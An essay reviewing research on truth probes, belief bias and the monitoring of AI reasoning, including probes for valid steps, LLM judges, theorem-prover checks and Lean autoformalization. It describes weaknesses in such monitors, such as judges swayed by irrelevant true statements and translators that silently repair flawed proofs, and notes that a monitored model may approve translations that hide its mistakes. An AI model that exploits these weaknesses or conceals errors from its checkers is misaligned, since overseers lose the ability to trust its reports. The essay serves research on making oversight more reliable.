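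The researchers next added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the probe had to classify answers by their truth, whichever answer the prompt demanded. The new probe's readings for general facts stayed roughly the same over long conversations. But its readings could still reverse for questions about the conversation's own subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences) after a conversation in which the model's side claimed to be conscious. Replaying a script instead of having the model generate the conversation had a similar effect.

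One explanation is that the probe measures whether a statement is true given the earlier remarks, which serve as premises. Another is that it measures which answer suits the role the model is playing. In a scripted debate between a speaker who claimed to be conscious and one who denied it, the probe's readings swung back and forth after a few turns. The role explanation fits this better, because premises only accumulate during a debate.

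Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested in another way whether probes track the expected answer. In their "expectation-inverted" data, the user asks Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because a false statement is what the user asked for, they labeled false statements as honest and true ones as lies. On these labels, a probe for plain truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for the expected answer should have one near 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, which suggests that they track a mixture of the two or neither.

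The researchers also trained a probe on the expectation-inverted data and tested it on ordinary truths, where its AUROC was about 0.28. A probe that had learned the expected answer should have scored near 1, since a normal prompt calls for true statements, while one that had learned to detect falsehood should have scored near 0. The score is closer to 0, so the poor transfer comes partly from labels that count false statements as honest. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, which shows that the model's activations contain a direction that works for both kinds of prompt.

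### Logical truths

Ordinary truth probes transfer to logical statements. Ying and colleagues wrote five kinds of statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked well on the others. For example, probes trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

The logical items are true or false statements, not arguments. They include "99 < 100" and "If a = b and b = c, then a equals c", with false versions such as "If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c". The true statements are logically correct, but they are also accepted by nearly everyone and familiar from textbooks. No item combines a valid inference with a factually false conclusion, so the results do not show whether the probe tracks validity or truth.

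Turning an argument into an "if … then" sentence does not fully solve the problem, because in textbook logic such a sentence is true unless its first part is true and its second part is false. So "If all flowers need water and all roses need water, then all roses are flowers" is true because roses are flowers. The "if … then" sentences for the four example syllogisms are true, true, true and false, the same pattern as for truth given the premises. A better test statement would be the false claim that "All roses are flowers" follows from the two premises. A truth probe could then identify the invalid argument by detecting that this claim is false, provided that the model had worked that out.

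Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, showed that probes trained on simple facts can also work on statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama 3.1 8B, all their probes did better than chance on these statements. The truth of such statements depends only on the truth of their parts, so they do not test inference from premises either. However, the study suggests that results from older models may not hold for newer ones. Probes trained on positive statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, the main model in Schouten and colleagues' study, but succeeded for all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

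### Which similarity predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues also found a much better predictor of transfer between probes than ordinary cosine similarity. For two probe directions w_A and w_B, it is

cos_Σ = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine.

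The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the close fit less surprising. If probe B was trained on the test domain and works well there, a probe whose scores correlate with B's will usually work there too.

The ordinary and weighted cosines can differ widely, even in two dimensions. Let w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so the directions look almost opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, because nearly all the variance is along the first dimension, where the two probes have the same weight.

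Bertolazzi and colleagues found an unweighted cosine of about 0.6 between validity and plausibility. Researchers could calculate the weighted version from the activations for the syllogisms.

Truth directions can also differ in how general they are. Ying and colleagues extracted a series of directions from all their datasets together. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and up to 100% accurate on other data. After they removed the shared directions, the activations still contained directions that worked for one kind of statement and were nearly useless for the rest. A model could therefore have both a general truth direction and a separate signal for logical correctness, which a probe trained on facts might miss.

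### Retrieved facts and computed answers

To judge whether a conclusion follows, a model has to combine the premises. Probes trained on facts may be reading layers where the model has not yet done so. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that needed different amounts of processing. Probes for simple facts, such as which country a city is in, were nearly perfect from layer 4. For arithmetic, and for counting how many of five cities are in a given country, probes could detect truth only in much later layers.

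Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that only detected whether a city and a country belong together would fail in the same way, because true negated statements name the wrong country. Probes from the middle layers classified negated statements well.

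An early-layer probe of this kind would probably give "all roses are flowers" a high score regardless of the premises, because roses and flowers are closely associated. A later layer is a better place to look for an effect of inference, but a probe there can still fail. Probes trained on the location of one city generalised poorly to counting over five cities, even at layer 25. A probe trained on counting over two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city task, while a probe trained on the five-city task itself reached 0.82, so the information was partly available, but along a different direction.

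Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes trained on single operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, became less accurate with each extra operation, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline, and the largest model tested had 9 billion parameters. Still, these results give little reason to expect that a probe for retrieved facts will also detect the outcome of a computation, such as whether an argument is valid.

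### Probes trained to detect valid reasoning

Researchers could instead train a probe on validity directly. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, did something similar for planning problems. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on tasks such as stacking blocks, where an action is valid if the current arrangement permits it. For example, picking up a block is invalid if another block is on top of it. Linear probes could separate valid from invalid actions, in some cases even when the model's output probabilities did not. A model can therefore represent whether stated conditions permit something, at least after training on a narrow task in which plausibility plays little part.

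The evidence is less encouraging for reasoning in ordinary language. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) altered solutions to mathematics problems so that the reasoning was flawed but the final answer stayed correct. They then trained a probe on GPT-oss-20B's activations at the end of each solution, before the model graded it, using sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. The probe was about 89% accurate on new solutions of these two kinds, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model accepted.

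Sun and colleagues conclude that a correct answer corrupts the model's representation of validity. But validity and the model's verdict always had the same labels in the training data, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead, by the aliasing argument in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. It would then fail on every flawed solution that the model was going to accept. They checked that the probe could not learn from randomly assigned labels, but this does not rule out that the probe learned the verdict, because random labels are unrelated to both the verdict and validity.

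A second probe they trained provides better evidence for their view. Its training data also included flawed solutions the model had accepted, labelled as invalid, but it still classified such solutions at about chance. If the model had clearly represented the flaws along a direction separate from its verdict, this probe should have found that direction. The information may still be present at other tokens or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

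Their idea of validity is also broader than logical validity. They created some flaws by shuffling the steps of a solution, deleting an essential step or replacing the reasoning with a circular argument. In all these cases, the answer still follows logically from the original problem, even though the explanation is bad. It stops following only when they remove a necessary premise from the problem. The probe's failure therefore concerns the quality of an explanation as well as whether its conclusion follows.

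### The missing experiment

No study seems to have trained a truth probe on facts and then applied it to all four combinations of validity and plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues came closest with their balanced syllogisms, but they used their plausibility direction to steer the model's validity judgements rather than to read its activations. Their data and code are public, so others could run a first version of the experiment without collecting new arguments.

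The arguments would need one important control. Only the valid arguments with implausible conclusions are bound to have a false premise. A change in the reading after "all mammals can walk" could therefore come from the false premise and not from the inference. Giving every argument two false premises removes this difference:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds are mammals. All whales are birds. So all whales are mammals. | All fish can walk. All whales are fish. So all whales can walk. |
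| **Invalid** | All mammals can walk. All whales can walk. So all whales are mammals. | All mammals can walk. All whales can walk. So all mammals are whales. |

The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Train truth probes at every layer on positive and negated facts about unrelated subjects, including prompts that demand false answers.
2. Read each conclusion on its own, after its premises, and after equally false premises about something else.
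3. Repeat the readings with no question, with "Is the conclusion true?", with "Does it follow?" and with an instruction to answer wrongly.
4. Compare valid with invalid arguments separately for plausible and implausible conclusions.

The probe scores should all come from prompts with the same format. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text still separated true from false statements in a chat format, but that all its scores shifted. A researcher using a fixed threshold could mistake such a shift for an effect of the premises.

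The last step distinguishes the main possibilities. If the probe tracks truth in the world, validity should make no difference for either kind of conclusion. If it tracks truth given the premises, validity should make a large difference for implausible conclusions (0.88 in the earlier example) and a small one for plausible conclusions (0.045). If it tracks validity, the difference should be large for both.

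The small difference would be hard to measure. If readings for plausible conclusions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a comparison of 50 valid and 50 invalid arguments has a standard error of 0.02, so a difference of 0.045 would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 200 of each, the standard error falls to 0.01. Arguments with invented words would also help, because the readings for their conclusions start near the middle of the scale and can shift further.

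The evidence suggests that such a probe would track both truth in the world and truth given the premises, with the premises mattering more in later layers. It would then give "all roses are flowers" a high score at every layer. A low score would be more surprising, but would not by itself show that the probe had detected invalidity. If the score fell only when the model was asked whether the conclusion follows, and rose again when the model was told to give a wrong answer, the probe would be tracking the answer the model was about to give.

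## What this means for monitoring reasoning

A monitor can check a model's reasoning one step at a time by judging whether each conclusion follows from the statements before it. A monitor with a belief bias passes invalid steps that reach plausible conclusions, and flags valid steps whose conclusions are implausible because a premise is false or assumed for the sake of argument.

Passing an invalid step is often the more serious error, because human readers have little reason to check a step when its conclusion is plausible. Participants in Evans and colleagues' experiments accepted most invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so a human reviewer may miss many of the same steps as the monitor.

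Flagging valid steps causes the most trouble when a model reasons from a supposition. For example, a proof that there is no largest whole number can start by supposing that there is one, N. Every whole number is then at most N, and N + 1 is a whole number, so N + 1 is at most N. This is absurd, so the supposition is false. A monitor that flags the step to "N + 1 is at most N" because that conclusion is false rejects a correct proof. The same can happen when a model rules out a mistaken explanation of a software bug by working out what it would imply.

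### How a balanced test can mislead

The results of Bertolazzi and colleagues for Qwen2.5-32B can illustrate how large these errors might be. Suppose a developer used the model's direct answers as a monitor. It would pass 32.5% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, but only 2% of those with implausible ones. If r is the share of invalid steps that have plausible conclusions, then

miss rate = 0.325r + 0.020(1 − r).

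The table gives the miss rate in per cent, and also shows what happens if the model reasons before it answers.

| Invalid steps with plausible conclusions | Direct answers | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 5 | 1 |
| **50%** | 17 | 7 |
| **90%** | 29 | 12 |

A test with equal numbers of plausible and implausible conclusions would give a miss rate of 17%. In real reasoning, most invalid steps may well have plausible conclusions, since an absurd result often prompts a model to look for its mistake. If 90% do, the true miss rate is 29%. Reasoning makes the monitor much better, but the balanced test still understates its miss rate by about 40%.

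The monitor would also flag 39% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions and none of those with plausible conclusions. If 10% of valid steps have implausible conclusions, it would flag 3.9% of all valid steps. At that rate, a correct solution with 20 steps would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the monitor's errors are independent.

These figures come from testing an older model on short syllogisms. Newer models make few such errors on syllogisms, so the example illustrates how the miss rate depends on the mix of steps but doesn't estimate how often current monitors fail.

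Some evidence about r comes from mathematics. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on olympiad-level problems, such as finding the largest constant for which an inequality holds. One model judge checked the final answer. Four others looked for flawed reasoning, such as generalising from a few convenient numbers or leaving a logical gap. Requiring approval from all five judges lowered accuracy by up to 65.5 percentage points.

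For the model with the largest drop, 65.5% of all solutions therefore combined a right answer with reasoning that a judge rejected, so right answers must have made up at least that share of its flawed solutions. With r = 0.655, the monitor in the example would miss 22% of invalid steps. This estimate is rough because the judges make mistakes. The judge that checked calculations was only 71% accurate on the development set, although the other three were at least 91% accurate. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may produce fewer flawed solutions.

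### Model judges

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with a theorem prover on multi-step deductions. A program built each problem backwards from its conclusion, and a language model turned the symbols into a story. For the prover-based checks, a language model translated each step of a solution into logic, and Prover9 tested whether the step followed from the premises the solution cited. The table shows each method's percentage agreement with human annotators.

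| Method | Single steps | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge** | 77.25 | 71.46 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, with thinking** | 87.19 | 83.59 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro as judge** | 86.11 | 83.91 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash with Prover9** | 97.57 | 94.85 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2 with Prover9** | 98.80 | 95.22 |

The prover-based methods did better even though only the judges had a reference solution. The four annotators were graduate students who co-wrote the paper. They may have applied the same strict standard as the prover, which would favour the prover-based methods.

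Wu and colleagues believe that model judges put plausibility before logic. In one case, a solution concluded "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that the first two together imply the third. The prover rejected this step, but the judges accepted it, apparently by supplying the rule themselves. But the rule was among the problem's premises, so the conclusion did follow from the problem as a whole. The judges may have found the rule there instead of relying on plausibility.

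In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected a valid step that combined several inferences, so not all of the judges' errors were lenient. Wu and colleagues did not compare plausible and implausible conclusions for the same kind of step, so they infer the bias from individual cases rather than measure it.

Reasoning can also influence a judge that only has to assess the final answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether answers were correct, with and without showing them the reasoning. The table covers 500 factual questions, 23.2% of which Qwen3-8B answered correctly. Each entry gives the figure without the reasoning, then with it. The d′ values, calculated from the published percentages, measure how well a judge told correct answers from wrong ones.

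| Judge | Wrong answers passed (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 50 → 86 | 16 → 4 | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| **GPT-4o** | 30 → 29 | 11 → 17 | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 45 → 23 | 9 → 25 | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 29 → 8 | 9 → 44 | 1.88 → 1.59 |

The reasoning made Qwen3-8B much more lenient and the other judges stricter, though GPT-4o changed little. None of them became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the falls in d′ are small enough to be due to chance. The reasoning therefore mainly shifted the judges' criterion for accepting an answer. Claude was right more often with the reasoning (84.0% against 75.8%), but only because it became stricter and most of the answers were wrong.

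Better-written reasoning can sway strong judges too. Every judge accepted more of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers after seeing its reasoning. Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed. When the statements came at the end instead, the rate fell only to 39.2%.

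The judges had to assess truth, not validity, and how good the reasoning looked influenced whether the answer seemed true to them. This is the reverse of belief bias, where how believable a conclusion is influences whether the reasoning seems valid. The judges also gave their verdicts without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

### Probes for correct reasoning

A probe takes less compute to run than a model judge because it uses activations the model has already computed. Researchers have trained several probes to detect correct reasoning, but the training labels usually record something other than validity.

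Many probes are trained on the outcome of the whole problem. For example, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe for ProntoQA's deduction problems whose label at every step is the problem's final truth value. Labels based on whether the final answer is correct can also be wrong for individual steps. If a ten-step solution fails because of a mistake in step 8, the seven valid steps before it are labeled incorrect, and an invalid step is labeled correct if the solution still reaches the right answer.

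Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested what such a probe can detect. They trained it on reasoning by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, labeling every step by whether the final answer was correct. The probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

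The researchers then looked for the step at which a solution became impossible to rescue. They had the model complete its reasoning several times from different points and estimated

V_t = P(correct final answer | reasoning up to step t).

In some failed solutions, V_t starts above 0.1, then falls to 0.1 or below and stays there. The probe for the 8-billion-parameter model rated 81% of these solutions as more likely correct than not, compared with 47% of failed solutions that the model could still have rescued at every point tested. No individual probe located the fatal step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning.

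V_t does not measure validity either. A valid step can lower it by leading to a dead end, and an invalid step can leave it high if the model usually notices the mistake later. Subhnil and colleagues make this distinction and note that successful solutions can contain flawed steps.

Two other probes show that a signal can be useful without concerning validity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) labels a reasoning step by whether copying its activations into a run without reasoning produces the right answer. In *ThoughtProbe*, Wang and Xu (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish correct step-by-step solutions from direct answers, and it also tended to score the correct solutions above incorrect step-by-step ones. Using it to choose between lines of reasoning raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics to 38.2%, compared with 33.8%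 for the best alternative method.

The labels in *ReProbe* (2025) come closer to measuring validity because a language model judges whether each step is logically correct and relevant. But if the judge has belief bias, the probe will learn from biased labels. The table compares the main types of label.

| Source of the label | Valid step in a failed solution | Invalid step in a successful solution |
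|---|---|---|
| **Final answer** | Incorrect | Correct |
| **Chance of still succeeding** | Low if the step leads to a dead end | High if the model usually recovers |
| **Model judge** | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| **Theorem prover, with a faithful translation** | Correct | Incorrect |

Wu and colleagues' method could use a prover to label many reasoning steps, but a probe trained on those labels could still track plausibility instead of validity unless the steps covered all four combinations of the two.

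### Training and testing a monitor

Like a validity probe, a monitor for validity needs balanced data and a test set that includes new logical forms. Its training and test sets should also include steps that start from suppositions. Even balanced sets of short artificial arguments may differ from real reasoning in other ways.

The test results should give a separate error rate for each combination of validity and plausibility, so that users can work out the miss rate for their own mix of steps. Each group also needs enough items to show that the error rate is low. If a monitor makes no errors on n items, the 95% upper limit for its true error rate is about 3/n. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of invalid steps with plausible conclusions, it would need to catch about 300 of them without a miss. The English test set at SemEval had about 48 items in each group, so even a perfect result there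 is compatible with an error rate of 6%.

Reporting results separately for each type of argument can reveal changes that the average hides. In the final system by Akinfaderin and Diallo, five language model classifiers voted on each syllogism, and a logic solver decided three-to-two votes. The solver raised accuracy only from 93.4% to 94.3%. But the system passed 5.5% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions instead of 9.8%, and rejected 6.2% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions instead of 4.0%. A developer who worries most about accepting invalid arguments would take this trade. Steering to remove bias also needs separate results, because it can correct errors on conflict items while adding errors on congruent ones.

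If the available data contain few conflict items, training on those alone is not the answer. Validity and implausibility have the same labels on conflict items, so a probe could learn to approve whatever sounds false. It is better to keep all the items and give the conflict items more weight. With 900 congruent and 100 conflict items, each conflict item needs a weight of 9. The effective sample size is then

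(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,800² / 9,000 = 360,

so the probe would be roughly as noisy as one trained on 360 balanced items.

Conflict items are also the best guide for setting a monitor's threshold. The developer can decide what share of invalid steps with plausible conclusions the monitor can acceptably miss, set the threshold to match, and then check how many valid steps with implausible conclusions it flags.

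### Translation into logic

A theorem prover has no belief bias of its own, but its verdict depends on the language model that translates the argument.

Kartáč and colleagues measured the effects of translation and proof separately. On their validation data, a model with 4 billion parameters was 84.17% accurate when it judged syllogisms directly and 95.83% accurate when it translated them into formulas for the theorem prover Prover9 to check. When the model judged the translated formulas itself, it was only 79.22% accurate. The improvement therefore came from the prover, not the formal notation.

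The prover also helped uncover wrong labels in the dataset, which accounted for ten of the system's 21 apparent errors on the validation data. For example, the argument "All animals are flightless; all birds are animals; therefore, no birds can fly" was labeled invalid, although the conclusion follows from the premises. A monitor trained on such labels would learn to reject valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

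With syllogisms, bad translations mostly produce false alarms. Akinfaderin and Diallo's solver overruled the majority of the classifiers 30 times and was right in 19 cases. In the other 11, it rejected a valid argument because of a translation error. For example, one translation rendered "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as "No S are P" instead of "All S are P". Eight of the 11 arguments had implausible content, so belief may affect the translation as well, though the sample is too small to be sure.

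A method can mistranslate an argument and still reach the correct verdict. Muhamad and colleagues' method got every English test item right, but the example they print to explain it changes the argument. The original premises are that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and that any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline, and the conclusion is that all cats are animals. The translated premises are that all felines are animals and that all cats are animals, and the conclusion is that all cats are felines. Both arguments are invalid, so the verdict is still correct. The example may contain a slip, but checking only the verdicts would not have revealed it.

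### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as stated in Lean is correct. The written argument behind the proof could still be invalid, because a model may have fixed errors in it while translating it into Lean.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of a deliberately bad proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and states that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. The second claim is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative when x < 1. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

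Bastounis and colleagues also found differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. In one case, the written version bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem. The researchers claim that it does not verify every step of the written proof, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

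Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested whether translating a written proof into Lean preserves its mistakes. They changed a number or symbol in the proof, or deleted the reason for a step, and had seven models translate the result. For example, they might change "2x = 14" to "2x = 16" in a proof that starts from 2x + 3 = 17. A faithful translation would keep the mistake so that Lean could reject it. The models mostly failed to preserve these changes and often restored the original content.

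Repairs also happen in practice. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translated students' proofs in a linear algebra course into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the system corrected it because Lean would not otherwise accept the statement. The system did this even though it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning when the student was wrong.

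Such repairs can bring back the error pattern of belief bias, even if the prover itself is unbiased. If the conclusion is true, a valid proof often exists, and a capable model may find it while translating an invalid one. If the conclusion is false, no valid proof exists, so the model can succeed only by changing the statement. A checker that allows repairs will therefore pass many bad arguments for true conclusions and few for false ones.

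Changing the statement is a separate problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some formal statements in a benchmark are easier to prove than the original problems because they add helpful assumptions or simplify the goal. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids such changes and instructs the model to leave a proof unfinished rather than prove something else. LeanSide's results suggest that instructions alone may not prevent such changes.

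A stricter checker would translate one step at a time, give the prover only the premises that the step cites, and block other results. Gui and colleagues' method could then measure how many deliberately inserted mistakes remain after translation. In LeanSide, a model also translates the Lean statements back into ordinary language without seeing the student's proof. By comparing this version with their own proofs, students recognised 83% of the unfaithful translations. When a developer monitors a model, however, someone other than that model has to make the comparison, because the model may be biased towards approving a translation that hides its mistakes.

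### Reasoning that is not deductive

Most reasoning outside mathematics is meant to support its conclusion, not guarantee it. A doctor infers an illness from symptoms, and a programmer infers the cause of a bug from a log file. A monitor that checks for strict validity would flag nearly all of these inferences, including the good ones. Their quality depends on how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and it is legitimate to consider a conclusion's prior plausibility when judging how probable it is.

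Bayes' theorem shows how to combine the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the conclusion is false. Suppose a diagnosis has a prior probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A test result that is twice as likely if the diagnosis is correct as if it is wrong raises the odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If the monitor rates the evidence as stronger because the diagnosis was already plausible, it counts the prior twice. Multiplying by 4 again gives odds of 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

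A monitor for this kind of reasoning should therefore score the strength of the support and the plausibility of the conclusion separately. Separate scores also help with deductive arguments. In the argument that all whales can walk, the inference should pass but the conclusion should score low, so the developer knows to look for a false premise.
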